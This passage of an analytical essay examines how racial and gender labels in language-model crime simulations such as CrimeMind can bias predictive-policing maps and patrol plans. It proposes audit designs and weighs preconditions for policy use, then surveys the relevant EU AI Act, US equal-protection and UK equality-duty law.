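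Stops may also lead to more crime. Juan Del Toro and colleagues followed Black and Latino boys in *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops on adolescent black and Latino boys* (2019). Boys whom police had stopped reported more law-breaking over the following months, even after the researchers accounted for earlier behaviour. Psychological distress explained part of the link. The researchers couldn't assign stops at random, so some other difference between the boys may have contributed. Still, a simulation in which police contact can only reduce crime, as in the Dallas test, leaves out the possibility that stops increase it.

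The risk of being killed by police, the most serious harm, also varies by race and gender. In a 2019 study, Frank Edwards, Hedwig Lee and Michael Esposito estimated that Black men in the United States were about 2.5 times as likely as White men to be killed by police over their lifetimes, and Black women about 1.4 times as likely as White women. Men of every race faced a much higher risk than women. The higher risk to Black women would not show in figures for men and women combined, because so few of the people police kill are women.

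A crime map does not show the gender of offenders, so the simulated offenders may differ in gender from the people police stop. Suppose a language model greatly overstates robbery by Black women in one neighbourhood. The map would show more crime there, and the police might send more officers, who would probably stop mostly men. An audit that checked simulated men and women separately could find no bias in the men's decisions, even though real men faced more stops because of bias in the women's.

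Patrols can also affect neighbourhoods differently. Semsar and colleagues draw on Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow* to argue that residents of White neighbourhoods often see police as a source of safety, while police presence in Black neighbourhoods can cause fear and instability. Their measure of over-policing counts an extra officer in Canton the same as an extra officer in Sandtown-Winchester, the neighbourhood where police arrested Freddie Gray. If officers make more stops in Sandtown-Winchester, the same number of patrols places a greater burden on its residents.

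### Harm without any patrols

A simulation can also do representational harm, even if police never use it. CrimeMind's maps show real neighbourhoods, and its code is public, so anyone can run it and present the output as findings about Black people in Chicago. Employers, landlords or lenders could also treat the way a neighbourhood appears on the map as a scientific judgement about its residents. There is no direct evidence that any of this has happened with CrimeMind.

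A score can stigmatise someone even if it was never meant to describe their conduct, as happened with Chicago's list. John Hollywood, a researcher at RAND, said at the National Academies workshop that many people saw it as a list of "bad guys", even though it mainly predicted who would become a victim. R Street Institute describes how police warned Robert McDaniel, who had only a limited criminal record, because an algorithm had flagged him.

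A result can also be harder to challenge when it comes from a technical system. The programme in Pasco County was supposed to "reduce bias in policing by using objective data", and the company behind PredPol made a similar claim about leaving out race. Criminological theory gives a simulation further authority, because readers may take a pattern that fits the theory as confirmation of it.

New language models may then be trained on the published results. One of them could reproduce the same pattern in another simulation, and that simulation's developers might see the agreement as independent support. This loop could happen without police involvement, but it is also conjecture.

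### Finding unfair patrols before anyone is stopped

Simulation can also protect people. Lum and Isaac used it to show, without sending out any officers, that an algorithm would have concentrated patrols in Oakland's minority neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues recommend that authorities and residents use simulations of their own city to examine an algorithm before police adopt it. Without such tests, problems often come to light only through the people whom officers have stopped. Policing without algorithms does not guarantee fairness either, since ordinary hotspot mapping had similar problems in Baltimore.

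To measure harm to policed communities, a simulation has to count the burdens of policing as well as the crimes it prevents. The Dallas test could have officers stop ordinary citizens at a realistic rate and sometimes arrest the wrong person. On the usual settings, the plan prevented 2,708 crimes with 500 arrests. If officers also stopped 20 innocent people for every arrest, they would make 10,000 such stops, or about 3.7 for each crime prevented and an average of 2.5 for each of the 4,000 simulated citizens. The figure of 20 is invented, but a police force could replace it with its own data and break the results down by race and gender.

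Fewer patrols are not always fairer, because residents of high-crime neighbourhoods are also the most likely to be victims of crime. The protesters in Baltimore objected to slow responses to calls for help as well as to wrongful arrests. A useful test would therefore report crimes, response times and stops in each neighbourhood under each plan, so that residents could see what they would gain and lose.

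A biased simulation would be a poor way to judge any of these plans. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but a racial stereotype in the language model doubles simulated crime in the mostly Black one. A plan that sent twice as many officers there would look proportionate in the simulation. Before using CrimeMind to judge a patrol plan, a police force would need to rerun the test with the race labels removed or shuffled and check whether the plan still looked fair.

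## Whether simulated offenders should carry race and gender, and what the law requires

If a police force has to delete race labels before it can trust a patrol plan, a developer could save trouble by never adding them. The argument for omitting them has three premises: race does not itself motivate crime, the label invites stereotypes, and a developer can model the causes that matter directly. If all three are true, the label can do harm and has no benefit.

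### Race as a cause of crime

Most criminologists would accept the first premise. Robert Sampson and William Julius Wilson argued in 1995 that the same conditions, such as concentrated poverty and social isolation, produce crime in Black and White neighbourhoods. Black Americans are far more likely to live where those conditions are worst, so race correlates with crime without causing it.

However, how other people treat a man because of his race might affect whether he offends. In 2011 James Unnever and Shaun Gabbidon published a theory of African American offending in which experiences of racism are central. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025), which examines police searches in London, describes a related argument that police can add to alienation and a sense of injustice by searching some groups far more than others, and that these feelings may lead to vandalism,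 disorder and gang violence. A simulation without race can't test either idea, because nobody in it can suffer racial discrimination.

A developer could leave the word "Black" out of the offender's prompt and describe his experience instead, for example by stating that police have searched him six times this year and found nothing. But some part of the program has to select whom the police search, and that part needs his race as an input.

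### What the label adds

The second premise describes a real risk, but nobody has measured how large it is in CrimeMind. In other tests, the label sometimes changed little and sometimes made models more lenient towards Black people.

Deleting the race label could even make stereotyping worse. GPT-4's associations with Black people were more favourable when a prompt named their race than when only their dialect implied it. If something similar happens with simulated offenders, the word "Black" may be partly offsetting the effect of a South Side address, and removing the word would strengthen that effect. This is a guess, but it is a reason to test the simulation again after removing the label.

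Older work on hotspots supports the third premise well. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) reviews twenty papers, nearly all of which generate hotspots from simulated offenders or from equations derived from them. The model it discusses most closely produces hotspots without any racial label. Offenders move around a grid according to how attractive each place is for crime, and police make a place less attractive.

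Zeng and colleagues, who developed CrimeMind, already have household income figures for each area. They could use these to give each offender a rough income, which the prompt printed in the paper does not include.

They could also take most of the racial information out of the address. The program that moves offenders around needs their home addresses, but the language model doesn't. Its prompt could state that the man is 800 metres from home and has been on this street eleven times. This keeps his familiarity with the place, which is what criminologists think matters, and drops the list of South Side block groups. A criminal record is harder to rewrite, so some proxies for race would remain.

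The best objection to removing race is that it could make predictions less accurate. If a profile leaves out poverty, and poverty is more common among Black residents, a race label will improve the predictions slightly. The objection is partly valid for CrimeMind, whose profiles leave out poverty, but adding poverty would be a better fix than keeping race. For causes that nobody can measure well, such as a childhood spent around violence, race might still improve the average prediction. But the simulation would then treat every Black offender as if he had had the average Black childhood, which is a poor way to simulate individuals.

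### Why the data still need race

Removing race from the whole simulation, and not only from the prompt, would make racial unfairness impossible to see. It can be hidden even in police records that include race. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt and Bowers, 2026) examines how discrimination in stops can hide a racial disparity in the use of force.

Suppose officers stop 100 White people for serious reasons and use force on 20 of them. They stop 100 Black people for equally serious reasons and use force on 30, then stop another 100 Black people for trivial reasons and use force on 10. Overall, officers use force in 20% of stops in both groups, because the trivial stops lower the rate for Black people and hide the disparity in the serious stops.

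Leavitt and Bowers find a substantial racial disparity in force once they allow for plausible levels of discrimination in stops. They are much less sure that discrimination in the use of force causes the disparity, because that conclusion could fail if the chance that an encounter involves a minority civilian varied modestly between encounters.

A simulation can record even the encounters in which an officer looked at someone and walked on, but those records are useless for this purpose unless the stored data include each simulated person's race.

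### Gender is a different problem

The argument for removing race works less well for gender. Victims and police both describe most violent offenders as men, and no short list of measurable causes accounts for the difference. Income doesn't explain it, since women are poorer than men on average. If about half of CrimeMind's potential offenders are women, deleting the gender line would probably result in women committing about half of the simulated robberies.

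Including race and gender in simulated offenders' profiles also has drawbacks. In *Law in Silico*, one model matched the assault rate in two countries, but none of the simulated women committed an assault.

A developer could instead build the gender difference into the pool of offenders. If 800 of the 1,000 potential offenders are men, and the prompt doesn't mention gender, men will commit about 80% of the crimes. The assumption is then a single number that anyone can read and change. The right number depends on the offence, because the gender gap is narrower for shoplifting than for robbery. This method fails for crimes in which gender shapes the motive or the choice of victim, such as sexual assault and domestic violence, so simulations of those crimes need gender in the prompt.

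Gender stereotypes also distort a crime map less than racial stereotypes do. American cities are segregated by race but hardly at all by gender, so exaggerating Black men's crime moves the map's hotspots, while exaggerating men's crime in general raises the predicted crime by about the same amount everywhere.

### A simulation built to study discriminatory stops

These arguments point to a middle position, which keeps race in the stored data for audits but out of the prompt used to decide whether someone offends. This works well for an ordinary hotspot simulation but is harder to apply when the simulation is meant to study racial discrimination by police.

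In a simulation where officers choose whom to stop, if race appears in no prompt or rule, the officers can discriminate only through proxies. The simulation will show no direct discrimination because its developer ruled it out. If a language model plays the officers and is given each pedestrian's race, they may discriminate, but what the model has learned will determine how much. The result would measure the model, though readers could easily mistake it for a measurement of the police.

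Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation suggests a better design. As *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) describes it, black and white counters start at random on a grid, and a counter moves when too few of its neighbours share its colour. Segregation appears even when the threshold is only about 30%. The model needs the two colours to show segregation, but it stereotypes neither because both follow the same written rule. Researchers have since used simulations with racial groups to study fairness in other settings. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) tests ways of reducing people's tendency to pair off within their own race.

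For police stops, the developer could write the discrimination down as a number k:

P(stop) = b for White pedestrians and k × b for Black pedestrians behaving in the same way

As an invented example, suppose police stop a White man with probability b = 2% at each step, and a Black man k = 1.5 times as often. Over 50 steps, a White man has one stop on average and a Black man has 1.5. If each stop raises a man's chance of offending by 10% of its starting value, the Black men will be offending about 5% more often than the White men by the end of the run (1.15/1.10), although no offender's prompt has mentioned race. A researcher would rerun the simulation with k at 1, 1.5 and 2, and could take the effect of a stop from studies of real people.

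Race belongs in the officers' rule and in the stored data, but the offender's prompt can usually omit it. The exception is a simulation that includes the theory that a stop does more harm when a man believes police chose him for his race. The prompt then has to state that belief, which reveals his race, and I see no good way to avoid this. The honest course is to run the simulation with and without the belief and publish both results.

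### Three preconditions for using simulations in policy

Even when the prompt is written carefully, a city still has to decide whether it should act on the output. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), a paper for an April 2026 workshop, proposes three conditions for using language-model simulations of society in policy decisions.

They start from two worries. The first is misuse, because a simulation that accurately predicts people's behaviour is useful to anyone who wants to control them. A government could use a simulation of immigrants to design better services, or to find the most effective way to deport them. The second is that even well-meaning users could draw the wrong conclusions. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government never adopted, so ordinary accuracy tests don't work for many of the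 questions policymakers ask.

Their first precondition is that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs. Their main concern is representational harm, where a simulation can put an existing inequality into the policy record as if it were a technical finding. Later modellers may then calibrate against it. They argue that more data won't solve this because the historical data are themselves a product of discriminatory policy.

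Luo and colleagues would therefore give such a simulation a significant role in policy only if its developers have checked it against what the community reports as well as historical records, produced the calibration data with that community, and stated which differences between people the model can't capture. If they can't do this, they should limit it to populations they can validate, and the policy record should prominently state whom the simulation leaves out.

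The second precondition is that nobody should simulate populations without their participation. Residents may notice errors that technical reviewers miss. Participation also matters for democratic reasons, because a decision about where to send police involves competing values, and a simulation can turn it into a technical question that only the modelling team can answer. Luo and colleagues want residents to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help validate it, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation of the results, rather than only comment on finished results.

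The third is that nobody should run a simulation without accountability. When a decision goes wrong, the developer, the agency that commissioned the simulation and the policymaker can all blame one another. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who made each important choice. They want someone other than the commissioning agency to control validation, and affected people to have a defined way to challenge the result. They also call for public reports, updated over time, on how developers built each simulation and how agencies have used it.

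As described in its paper, CrimeMind would not meet these conditions. Zeng and colleagues compare it with police records and do not mention involving residents of the four cities. This is not unusual for research, and the conditions apply only when someone wants to use the results, but Zeng and colleagues recommend their method to policymakers for evaluating public safety interventions.

The obvious objection to consulting residents is the time and money it takes. A CrimeMind run takes about three hours, while a proper consultation could take months. In a hypothetical consultation, paying 30 residents $40 an hour for ten three-hour meetings would cost $36,000, not counting staff or an independent validator. That is a small sum for a big-city police department but a large one for a university team, so the burden is reasonable if it falls on the department that wants to use the simulation.

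Feasibility is the more serious problem. Thirty people can't represent the South Side, and the residents with time for ten meetings may not be the ones police stop. Residents, like police, can also be wrong about who commits crime in their area, yet Luo and colleagues count any divergence between the simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. Their claim that there is no independent ground truth is too strong for violent crime, since victims describe offenders to survey interviewers without going through the police. It holds better for drug offences, and for any single neighbourhood, where the survey has too few respondents.

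Limiting a simulation to groups that developers can validate would make little sense for a crime map. A simulated Chicago without its Black residents would be useless and would leave out many of the people crime hurts most. In practice, this precondition would often mean not using the simulation at all, a result Luo and colleagues might accept.

The preconditions are also voluntary. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, which would leave time to establish norms while the field is small. That is plausible, but a police department in a hurry can ignore norms, and stopping it would require a law.

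### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing simulated offenders, but it mostly doesn't cover them. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence, if they do so "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since February 2025. Its rationale is that the authorities should judge people on what they have done.

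A natural person is a real human being, and the Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. CrimeMind's offenders are invented, and Zeng and colleagues draw their attributes from totals for whole areas. On a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover them. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* do not discuss invented people in their section on crime prediction. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

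The legal position changes once someone applies the results to a real person. According to the guidelines, using a profile of a type of offender to predict what a particular individual will do counts as profiling that individual. Suppose simulated men with a certain age, address and nationality often choose robbery, and a police force flags a real man because he matches. Flagging him could be illegal even though every offender in the simulation was invented.

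Whether the ban applies would depend on the word "solely". The European Commission writes that other elements take a system outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful", such as verifiable facts that link the person to a crime. It is unclear whether two old thefts would be enough to justify a prediction of robbery. A system that falls outside the ban for this reason is normally high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

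Area forecasts fall outside the ban because in principle they don't assess any individual. But if police use an area's score to judge a person who lives there, the Commission treats the system as making a prediction about that person.

The high-risk rules have the same gap. The European Commission published draft guidelines on them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include those that forecast burglary in a neighbourhood or give neighbourhoods criminality scores, provided they do not profile individuals. A crime map from CrimeMind would apparently be excluded too, even if race labels had moved every hotspot on it, because the classification depends on whether the system assesses real people, not on whether it uses race.

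An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The bans already apply, but about a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement.

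The same amendment makes some audits easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A developer who copies profiles from real survey respondents might need that legal basis, but one who invents every offender probably doesn't, because an invented person's race isn't personal data.

Other European law still applies where the AI Act doesn't. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, an algorithm that predicts reoffending. Investigators had found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, breached privacy law and risked discrimination. Unlike simulated offenders, though, the people OxRec scored were real and had files.

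### The United States

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits how the government may use race. When a government distributes burdens or benefits based on individuals' race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly tailored means. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test.

It is an open question whether a race label on an invented offender triggers strict scrutiny. A resident could argue that the city used race to decide where to send police. The city could reply that it classified no real person and that its map applies equally to everyone on a block. The city probably has the stronger argument for a map, but its argument would be much weaker if officers used simulated offenders to decide whom to stop. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that New York's police had violated equal protection, partly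 by targeting racial groups for stops because of their share of local crime suspects.

If a court accepted the city's argument, the resident would have to prove a discriminatory purpose. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), unequal effects alone are not enough. The Supreme Court added in 1979 that officials must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A police chief who never knew a label had moved the hotspots would have had no such purpose.

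Statistics rarely prove discriminatory intent. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia had found that people who killed White victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those who killed Black victims. The Supreme Court upheld McCleskey's death sentence because the study didn't prove that anyone had discriminated in his case. Similarly, a paired test on a crime simulation can show that the word "Black" changed the output, but not that anyone at the police department intended it to.

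Disparate-impact rules avoid this problem because they concern effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, which includes most large police departments. The Justice Department's Title VI regulations also used to prohibit practices with discriminatory effects. Private citizens have been unable to sue under those regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so enforcement depended on the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed that prohibition from its regulations.

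Some states still allow claims based on discriminatory effect alone. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local governments over methods that have a discriminatory effect by race or gender. In 2013 an Illinois appeals court allowed a neighbourhood group to pursue a claim under the act over how Chicago deployed its police. A Chicago resident could therefore challenge a patrol plan based on CrimeMind without proving that the police intended to discriminate, which would be much harder to do in Dallas.

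### The United Kingdom

British law puts the first burden on the police. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires public authorities in England, Wales and Scotland, including the police, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their functions. The duty covers race and sex.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to police software in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. He won on this point even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force had broken the law because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out, either by testing the software for racial and gender bias or by having someone independent test it. The court found it understandable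 that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but held that this did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty.

A British force that planned patrols with simulated offenders would face the same question. The duty applies to what the police do, so it would still apply even though the offenders were invented and the output was a map of areas. A force that bought CrimeMind and relied on its hit rate would probably be in breach, because a hit rate doesn't measure bias. It would need something like the audit described earlier.

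However, the duty covers only the process, so a force can test a simulation, find a modest bias, consider it seriously and carry on. Residents would then have to claim indirect discrimination under the same Act, and the force could defend itself by showing that the plan was a proportionate way to reduce crime.

No British court appears to have considered a simulation of this kind. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 tasks for which police in England and Wales might use language models within five years. The tasks include transcribing interviews and summarising reports, but not simulating offenders. Calder and colleagues also see a lack of specific guidance on the practical risks these tools pose as a case moves through the justice system.

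### Tracing a patrol to a simulation

All these laws are of little use to someone who can't show that a simulation affected them. Suppose police stop a man on a South Side block. The officer's report gives a reason for the stop, such as a bulge in the man's jacket, but not why the officer was on that block. A supervisor chose the block using a map, and perhaps recent complaints and a hunch. The map came from a simulation that made 50,000 decisions, and the race labels were in prompts that may not have been saved.

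Even when software names a single person, it can be hard to find out how it produced that output. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after a facial recognition program linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges, and the police still don't know exactly how the software reached its result. But Lipps at least knew that there had been a match and that it was wrong. The man on the South Side can't point to a similar error, because a crime map doesn't name anyone.

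He would also struggle to prove that the race labels caused his own stop. Suppose the labels led police to send 20% more officers to his neighbourhood, and stops there rose from 100 a month to 120. The labels caused 20 of the 120 stops, but nobody can tell which, so the chance that they caused his is one in six. A civil court usually requires proof that a cause is more likely than not. Residents who sued over the whole patrol plan would avoid this difficulty, since they would only have to show that the plan was biased.

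To do that, they would need the prompts, the exact version of the language model and the random numbers from the run, and the developer might call some of these trade secrets. Luo and colleagues argue that, in American law, equal protection and disparate-impact claims both need a decision that someone can trace to an identifiable person or body, and that undisclosed choices inside a simulation leave nothing to trace. A city could solve much of the problem by requiring its police to keep these records and to disclose publicly that they use a simulation, so that people know to ask for the records.
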